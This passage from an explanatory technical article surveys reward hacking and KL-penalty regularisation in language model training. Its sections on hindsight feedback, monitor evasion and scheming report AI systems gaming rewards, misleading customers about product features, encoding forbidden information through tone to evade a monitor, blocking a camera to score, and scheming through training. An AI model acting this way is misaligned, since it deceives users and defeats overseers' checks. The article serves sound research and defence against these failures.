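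Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to measure how reliable each reward is. For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to switch the response's score from above average for that prompt to below, or the reverse. Responses that need only a small change have less influence on training, and those that need the least can even push training in the opposite direction.

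On a summarising task with λ = 0.01, the new method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 21 to 60 per cent. The win rate before reinforcement learning was 15.7 per cent, so the penalty alone had produced only a small gain. With λ = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the new method. A penalty was therefore still useful in this case, but far from sufficient.

### Rewards that a program can check

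Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 (a Chinese open-weight model) and OLMo (a family of openly documented American models) dropped the KL penalty in 2025 when training on problems with checkable answers. They wanted their models to be able to move further from the starting point. The developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, kept the penalty because it made training more stable.

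Dropping the KL penalty is reasonable when the checker makes few mistakes, because the penalty then has less to protect against. The rows for fixed rules in the table above are consistent with this. But checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, and the penalty's effect on those is less obvious.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny language model that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Because both earned the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty should keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the accepted wrong one 10 per cent, the odds remain 6:1 however small the penalty weight λ is. The best policy can then give the right answer at most about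 86 per cent of the time.

Training without a penalty could do better than this, because all the problems shared the same model parameters. If the checker accepted a particular wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 steered the model away from it. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13 to 2.5 per cent. Raising λ to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy dropped from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

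The reverse happened when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. The model was therefore never trained to avoid that answer, and at a higher learning rate, training without a penalty made it much more common. Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty holds the model to the reference policy's mixture of right and wrong accepted answers, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training without a penalty would produce. Their model had about 100,000 parameters and they planted the wrong answers themselves, so it is still unclear how often either case arises in large models.

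## What can go wrong while the KL divergence stays small?

Some developers adjust the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A low divergence is meant to show that the policy still behaves much like the reference policy, but it can stay small despite large changes in behaviour because it is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own outputs. An output can become a hundred thousand times more likely and hardly change that average if it is still rare. An answer that the policy has stopped giving does not enter the average. The divergence also measures distance from the reference policy, which may be an imperfect copy of the people or system that developers trust.

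### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Suppose each output of the reference policy has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t, for any t above 1. The mean reward is then 2. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above some threshold t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean reward |
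|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20.0 |

Rewards above t average 2t, so giving them a probability of 10/t adds about 20 to the mean whatever t is. The divergence is roughly (10/t) × ln(10t), which shrinks towards zero as t increases because the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. If the enormous rewards are mistakes, the mean reward rises from 2 to about 22 without any benefit to users.

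Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is possible whenever the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any target mean reward, however high, and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The formula for the best penalised policy also fails, because the sum Z is infinite.

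This cannot happen with light-tailed rewards. For example, if the reward exceeded t with probability exp(−t), its mean would be 1, and any policy that raised the mean by 10 would have a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that earns a very high reward but is no more useful than the reference policy, which is less damage than the name suggests. Training a policy that differs from the reference in one output per thousand is mostly just a waste. The outcome could be worse if a single bad output can do great harm, because their result about usefulness assumes that true value is light-tailed.

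They also prove a reassuring result for rewards that equal the true value plus an independent error. If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. This can fail when the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The reward is exactly right for responses with a true value below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre responses in between, its error averages zero but is more widely spread than the true values. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to mediocre responses that the reward model has overrated.

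They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings that received too high a reward from the larger model. Outputting the best of these 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

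The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out extreme rewards elsewhere, but it is decent evidence that this particular failure was not a problem for those models. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true reward eventually fell under heavy optimisation, which still needs explaining. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent.

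A limit on the reward rules out the extreme version of this failure. If no response can score more than 10 points above another, an output given once in a thousand responses adds at most 0.01 to the mean. Scores from rubrics and answer checkers usually have such limits. But a limit can do harm when real outcomes can be extreme. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

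### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference policy is usually a language model trained to imitate people. Developers may trust those people never to do certain things, but the penalty keeps the new policy close to the model's imitation of them rather than to the people themselves.

Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so two houses that are each within a mile of the station are within two miles of each other. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergence does not satisfy it. Suppose human shop assistants never invent a discount, but a model trained on their conversations does so once in 200. The divergence KL(humans, model) is −ln(0.995), or 0.005 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. A new policy that always invents a discount has a divergence of ln(200), or 5.3 nats,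 from the model. Its divergence from the humans is infinite, because it does something they never do.

The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. It assumes an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will continue to behave as they always have. Another is that they will do so until something unprecedented happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot favour either hypothesis, because both fit it equally well.

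The second hypothesis needs a longer program, because it must also describe the event and the reward. If that takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Once the event happens, a policy can switch to earning nearly the maximum reward, and its total divergence will be at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number shrinks extraordinarily slowly.

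Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so the researchers also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy trained from the same model played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had trouble finding a fixed penalty that worked, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

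The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

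With a KL divergence of ten nats, a policy can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that, in even one in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's.

Most of the policy's KL divergence came at the start, when it switched to silence. After a few empty turns, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further ones, so staying silent added very little divergence. This is why the total divergence matters more than the divergence per token. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 per token, and doubling the conversation's length would halve that. But when the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies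 were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

The experiment confirms that a policy can adopt simple, unhuman behaviour while its KL divergence from an imitator stays small. But it does not confirm the more worrying part of the theory, that maximising reward is itself simple enough to keep the divergence small, since silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Mixtral and the training method were also too weak to show the full failure in the theorem, and the outcome was poor teaching, not a catastrophe.

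Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose a shop assistant recommends the cushioned shoe 70 per cent of the time and the cheap shoe 30 per cent under one model, and 60 and 40 per cent under another. The cautious policy uses 60 and 30, and asks a person for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time. If one of the models describes the person correctly, no action is more likely under the cautious policy than under the person. A policy's divergence from the cautious policy is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

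The guarantee again depends on realizability, and someone has to be available to answer requests for help. These requests must eventually become rare, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but there could be many before then. Staying close to what a person might do also limits how far the system can surpass that person. The largest obstacle is computation, because nobody knows how to approximate the method well for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

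### Minority answers disappear

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons. A's Bradley–Terry score is then higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln(1.5), and the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the policy gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

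| People who prefer A | Policy gives A, λ = 1 | Policy gives A, λ = 0.1 | Policy gives A, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result and reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. If a model trained this way is asked how best to reduce income inequality, for example, it could present the most popular view as almost the only one.

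The KL divergence can stay small even when a policy stops giving some answers entirely. Going from 50–50 to 98–2 produces a divergence of about 0.6 nats, and dropping B completely would raise it only to 0.69. If a policy drops answers that made up a share q of the reference policy's output and keeps the others in proportion, its divergence is −ln(1 − q). Dropping answers that together made up a tenth of the output therefore produces a divergence of only 0.11 nats. The divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_ref, π), is infinite whenever the policy completely drops an answer that the reference policy gave.

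Amplifying the majority filters out noise when a question has a right answer and labellers make independent slips, because the majority is then more reliable than a single labeller. Slocum and colleagues mention that people disagree about 37 per cent of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be noise. But the formula treats a slip and a considered minority opinion the same way.

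Their remedy splits the KL penalty in two. One part rewards variety in the policy's output, and the other penalises outputs that the reference policy finds unlikely. Ordinary training gives both parts the weight λ. If the weight on variety is a instead, the best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/a) × exp(r(y)/a)

With a = 1, the 60–40 split stays at 60–40. But when λ = 0.1, this setting also raises the reference policy's probabilities to the power 0.1, so an answer that was a million times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely before rewards are counted. Many such answers are nonsense. That may partly explain why quality fell when Slocum and colleagues put a lot of weight on variety, and why a moderate setting worked best. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, their method solved about 10 per cent more than DPO. DPO did better on easy and medium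 problems, where one good approach is usually enough.

Variety also shrinks when all the correct answers earn the same reward, although their relative odds should not change under the formula for the best policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of problems with many correct solutions and a program that tells the solutions apart. Training on checkable rewards reduced the variety of a 3-billion-parameter model's correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. In Python, the model found more than one kind of solution to 73 of 128 test problems before training, and to as few as 22 after one form of training.

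Seven frontier models were almost always right but kept giving the same solution. Two of their correct answers to the same problem differed only 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the most varied of the small models. Asking more often didn't add much variety. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 map-colouring puzzles, and each set of eight contained an average of 1.16 different colourings.

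The cause here is how training proceeds. A solution that is slightly more common at the start is reinforced more often, becomes more common still, and displaces the others. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied path-finding theoretically in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* and found that variety keeps falling even after a model gets every training problem right. A KL penalty slowed this decline but could lower accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that using a penalty to keep variety reduced correctness somewhat on average, though it worked well in two subjects where the starting model was already varied. They got better results by storing one example of each correct solution the model had found and training on all of them equally, though this cannot preserve a solution the model never found.

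At the usual settings, then, a KL penalty protects very little variety, and in some methods it cannot help at any setting. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies training in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The copy gives more probability to answers that resemble the one it was shown, and that answer is usually a common one. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of answers, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both groups, while this method lost one at every penalty strength tested.

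### A heavier charge for rare outputs

Cohen and colleagues prove that it would be worse to limit total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some outputs to others, instead of KL divergence. With a limit of 1 per cent, a policy could do something 1 per cent of the time that a perfectly trustworthy reference policy would never do. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy can't produce any output that has zero probability under the reference policy.

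Chi-squared divergence is more promising. It averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the logarithm of the ratio:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

In the example with enormous rewards, the KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.00015 as the threshold rises. The chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in all three rows, so a penalty based on it would not shrink as the outputs became rarer.

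*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a modified version of DPO, which replaces the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

To compare the two penalties fairly, we can set each to allow the same real improvement. We reuse two cases from the previous section. In the first, a truly better response has a reference probability of 1 per cent and a reward 1 higher than the others'. In the second, a bad output has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward that is 2 too high.

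| Penalty | Policy gives the better response | Policy gives the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 0.14 | 93% | 62% |
| Chi-squared plus KL, λ = 0.01 | 93% | 0.02% |

The combined penalty distinguishes these cases much better, but only because the bad output is much rarer than the good one. If the reference policy produced a bad output 1 per cent of the time and the reward model overrated it by 1, the policy would produce it 93 per cent of the time under either penalty. The combined penalty also preserves minority preferences only slightly better. With λ = 0.1, it turns a 60–40 preference into about 92–8.

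Chi-squared divergence also has a theoretical advantage. If a reward model's errors on the reference policy's outputs have standard deviation σ, the average error under a new policy can differ from the average under the reference by at most σ√χ². KL divergence gives no such general limit, as the heavy-tailed example shows. The chi-squared limit doesn't help in that example either, because σ is infinite there. Huang and colleagues use a limit of this kind to prove that, with enough comparisons, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference policy gives reasonably often.

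The proof for this remedy relies on the same convenient assumptions, namely that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward has a limited range, and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. The guarantee also includes a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the reward. For R = 5 this is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak unless the dataset is enormous. The best penalty strength also depends on quantities that developers don't know, so they can't determine it directly from their data.

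### Penalising the states a policy reaches

When an agent acts many times, small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic patient, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. propose penalising differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action.

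Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ, above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by 2. If χ² is 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.82. If χ² is 25, the formula allows it to fall by as much as 1.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give this kind of guarantee.

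They tested the idea on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, a small grid world, and a language model, for which a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward in four of these five settings, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
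| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

Most of the improvement in the insulin task came from counting states, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not do, so the table shows each method's best result rather than its typical one.

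When a language model writes a single response, penalising states is the same as penalising actions, because the whole response counts as one action. The distinction matters for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but a penalty on states is harder to apply there because nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its outputs. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on states is as vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards as one on actions.

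The correlation is the weakest part of the argument, since measuring it requires the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) therefore trains a policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and χ² of 5, its bound guarantees a gain of 1.0 instead of 0.82. Across five simulated tasks, its policies also had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

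They still have to choose a value for the correlation. Both guarantees also exclude policies that enter states the reference policy never visits. A correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour gives no information about the reward in such states, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. In principle the chi-squared penalty for entering them is infinite, but in practice it is only as large as the second network's estimate.

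## What does a fixed horizon hide?

A reward or penalty can only reflect consequences that occur before measurement ends. How much it misses depends on four lengths of time, which people often conflate when they discuss "the horizon". Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant on conversations that shoppers rate as soon as each one ends.

| Horizon | What it measures | In the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
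| Feedback | How long after the advice a person judges it | A few seconds, before the shoes arrive |
| Credit | How far ahead training looks for rewards when it updates an action | With γ = 0, only the reward for the current message; with γ = 1, the final rating too |
| Episode | How long one bounded stretch of interaction lasts | One conversation |
| Planning | How far ahead the trained system in fact plans or cares | This sentence, this sale or next year's profits |

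Developers set the feedback, credit and episode horizons, but the planning horizon is a product of training that nobody sets directly. Lengthening one of the four need not lengthen the others. A conversation could last all day and still end with a rating two months before the sole comes off. (A learner's error about a person's own discount factor, which can ruin an inferred reward, is a separate problem.)

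### Ratings that come too early

A customer who rates advice before receiving the product is rating a prediction, which the assistant can influence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how badly training on such ratings can go. They trained chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise simulated customers about products, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every option's price and eight of its features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features.

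The researchers scored each decision by its true utility. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price the customer paid.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. As training on these judgements continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three settings. The remedy was to postpone the judgement until the simulated customer had made a decision and a language model had simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television was not 8K. The table gives the shopping results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

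| Training method | Judgement made | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's information did not specify the resolution.

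Unlike evaluators who see only part of an agent's work, these customers saw the whole conversation, but they didn't know what would happen afterwards. Hindsight helps because the simulator does not see the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes. The simulator may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on the chatbot's claims. When the 7-billion-parameter model did the simulating itself, true utility under reinforcement learning still reached 0.12.

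How much hindsight is enough depends on how long consequences last. If the customer sees N steps of consequences, the part they miss can change a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (range of rewards per step) / (1 − γ)

With a range of 1 and γ = 0.9 per day, two months of hindsight reduces this limit from 9 to 0.016. With γ = 0.99, two months only reduces it from 99 to 54, and a year reduces it to 2.5.

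Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgements and half used one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
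| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, and would have slightly preferred the misleading one.

The training used only simulated customers. To check them, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer every time, and people's purchases matched the simulated ones 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the simulation works for this kind of shopping, where one stated requirement decides whether a purchase succeeds. It is much weaker evidence that simulation would work for advice on a career or an illness, where a simulator would have to predict far more.

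Hindsight also misses some failures, because buyers learn only about the item they bought. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't reveal that they could have spent $180 less.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about delayed judgements in ordinary life. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The study recorded 182 conversations and 71 follow-up ratings. People mostly revised their trust downwards (p = 0.045), and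 attributed the changes to checking outcomes and other sources, not simply to the passage of time. Eight people are too few to estimate how large the problem is, but the direction of the change agrees with the simulations.

### Learners that ignore the future, and selection that does not

Shortening the credit horizon looks like a simple way to stop a system from manipulating people for later gain. If training never credits an action with later rewards, the system has no incentive to change people to obtain them.

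The worry behind this idea concerns systems that change the data they will later receive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. Such shifts are not always bad, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts.

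Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see whether a learner that should ignore the future does so. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learner should defect, and with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm it almost always did.

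Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learner's settings. It trains many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each update still took no account of future rewards. This happened even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. They suggest that selection favours cooperators because a learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated. Its latest reward is therefore about 0, while a habitual defector's is −0.5.

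Something similar can happen without a population. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action, and with γ = 0 it still settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. If a learner tends to repeat its last action, its estimate for each action comes mostly from steps that followed the same action. The estimates then include the effect of the previous choice, and the two actions look about equally good.

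The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage in selection. Swapping lowered cooperation to near its original level in most versions of the tests, though with ten learners and selection after every step it still reached 20 per cent.

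It did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the articles used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60 per cent, recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones of the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on readers into the simulation, so it shows only that a selection step can strengthen them, not how strong they are on a real news site.

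Companies also select among models outside the training algorithm. Suppose a shop trains 20 assistants on the rating of each conversation, then keeps the one whose customers spend most over the next three months. The training updates use only ratings of single conversations, but the final choice favours anything that brings customers back, including dependence on the assistant. Choosing once among 20 assistants applies far less selection pressure than millions of training updates, but the pressure accumulates if the company repeats the process with every release.

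### How far ahead a trained system cares

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which an action's consequences affect the updates to the system. The two differed under population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' tests, though developers can easily assume that they are the same.

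The distinction matters in practice when an assistant has memory between conversations. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on each shopper, and a note from the first visit makes a sale on the second visit easier. If training scores the assistant's actions in the first conversation only by that conversation's rating, writing the note earns no credit for the later sale. If training scores them by the sum of both ratings, the incentivised episode spans both visits, even if the engineers call each conversation an episode. To find out which is the case, someone has to trace which ratings are used to score the actions in each conversation.

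Even a correctly measured incentivised episode does not determine what the system will care about. Carlsmith's main reason is that goals do not come with time limits. A system trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may learn the goal "solve this problem", which does not include the five-minute limit. A system may also measure time in tokens or steps during training, and it is unclear how many days that limit would correspond to once the system acts in the world. A system might also begin with a jumble of habits and impulses, reflect on them, and conclude that it wants something long-term, as some people do after studying ethics. Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about AI from this human example, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

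There are also good reasons to expect a system's goals to stay within the episode. Training does not directly reward caring about what happens afterwards, and it penalises such concern whenever it lowers reward within the episode. If the system spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future mathematicians to solve the problem, it scores badly and the next update discourages writing such letters. Developers can apply this pressure deliberately by offering the system a choice between 5 gold coins now and 50 after the episode, then penalising it if it chooses the 50.

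That works only while the system does not understand that it is in training. A system that understands this and wants as many coins as possible over all time might take the 5 so that training does not change its goal, and the result would look exactly like success. This is the beginning of what Carlsmith calls scheming, performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later.

Carlsmith considers another route, in which training extends a system's goals further into the future because a long-term schemer would score better. However, training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the score. Slightly lengthening the horizon of a system's curiosity may not improve its score if the system still could not escape modification within that time. Similarly, no tiny change to a man's brain would turn a wish to spend the evening with his family into concern for the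 distant future. Carlsmith finds this objection plausible but not decisive, because training produces many improvements that people would not have expected small steps to reach.

Overall, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. This assumes that developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system on varied and long real-world tasks, and that the system is somewhat better than humans and aware of its situation. Training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. The estimate rests mainly on arguments of this kind, and Krueger and colleagues' tests do little to confirm or refute them. The policy in their cooperation test had a single parameter, so the test could show which behaviour training favours but not what goals a large model would develop.

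A short training target can produce behaviour with a longer reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. Carlsmith notes that training on long texts also rewards a model for early work that helps it predict later tokens, so the incentivised episode is longer than a single token. However, the ability to write a coherent paragraph is not evidence that a model has a goal that reaches beyond training.

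The trend towards longer episodes makes part of this debate less important. Developers who train an agent on tasks that take days directly reward planning over days, so we can expect such planning without a theory of how goals might outgrow the episode. It remains unclear whether the agent would also care about what happens after the task ends.

### Taking foresight from the overseer

If long credit horizons reward long schemes, developers could keep training short-sighted and get the foresight from people. This is the idea of MONA, a method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA chooses the action a in state s that maximises

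r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can recognise, because later rewards don't count towards earlier actions.

The researchers tested this in three settings with a known way to cheat. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. The reward for the tests had a weight of 0.1. If the code would pass 60 per cent of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, the thorough set would earn 0.1 + 0.6 and the easy set 0.1 + 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour easy tests. MONA leaves out the reward for the code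 when it updates the test-writing step, so both sets earn 0.1.

Across ten runs of each method, models given ordinary training wrote easy tests and earned higher measured rewards than MONA's models, but their code did worse on a separate set of good tests. As the tie in the example suggests, though, MONA removes the reason to write easy tests without adding a reason to write thorough ones, so the good result probably came partly from the model's habits before training.

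In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In all five runs, ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their results.

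The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. By first pushing one block in front of the camera, the agent could score with both blocks, and would lose only 0.2 points even if this took 20 extra moves. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval from its overseer pushed in one block and stopped. Agents with longer credit horizons learned to block the camera. But if the overseer's estimates were very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

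The researchers also tried a fourth setting, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude across a series of auctions. The agents experimented with collusion but did not settle on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### Should overseers see the outcome?

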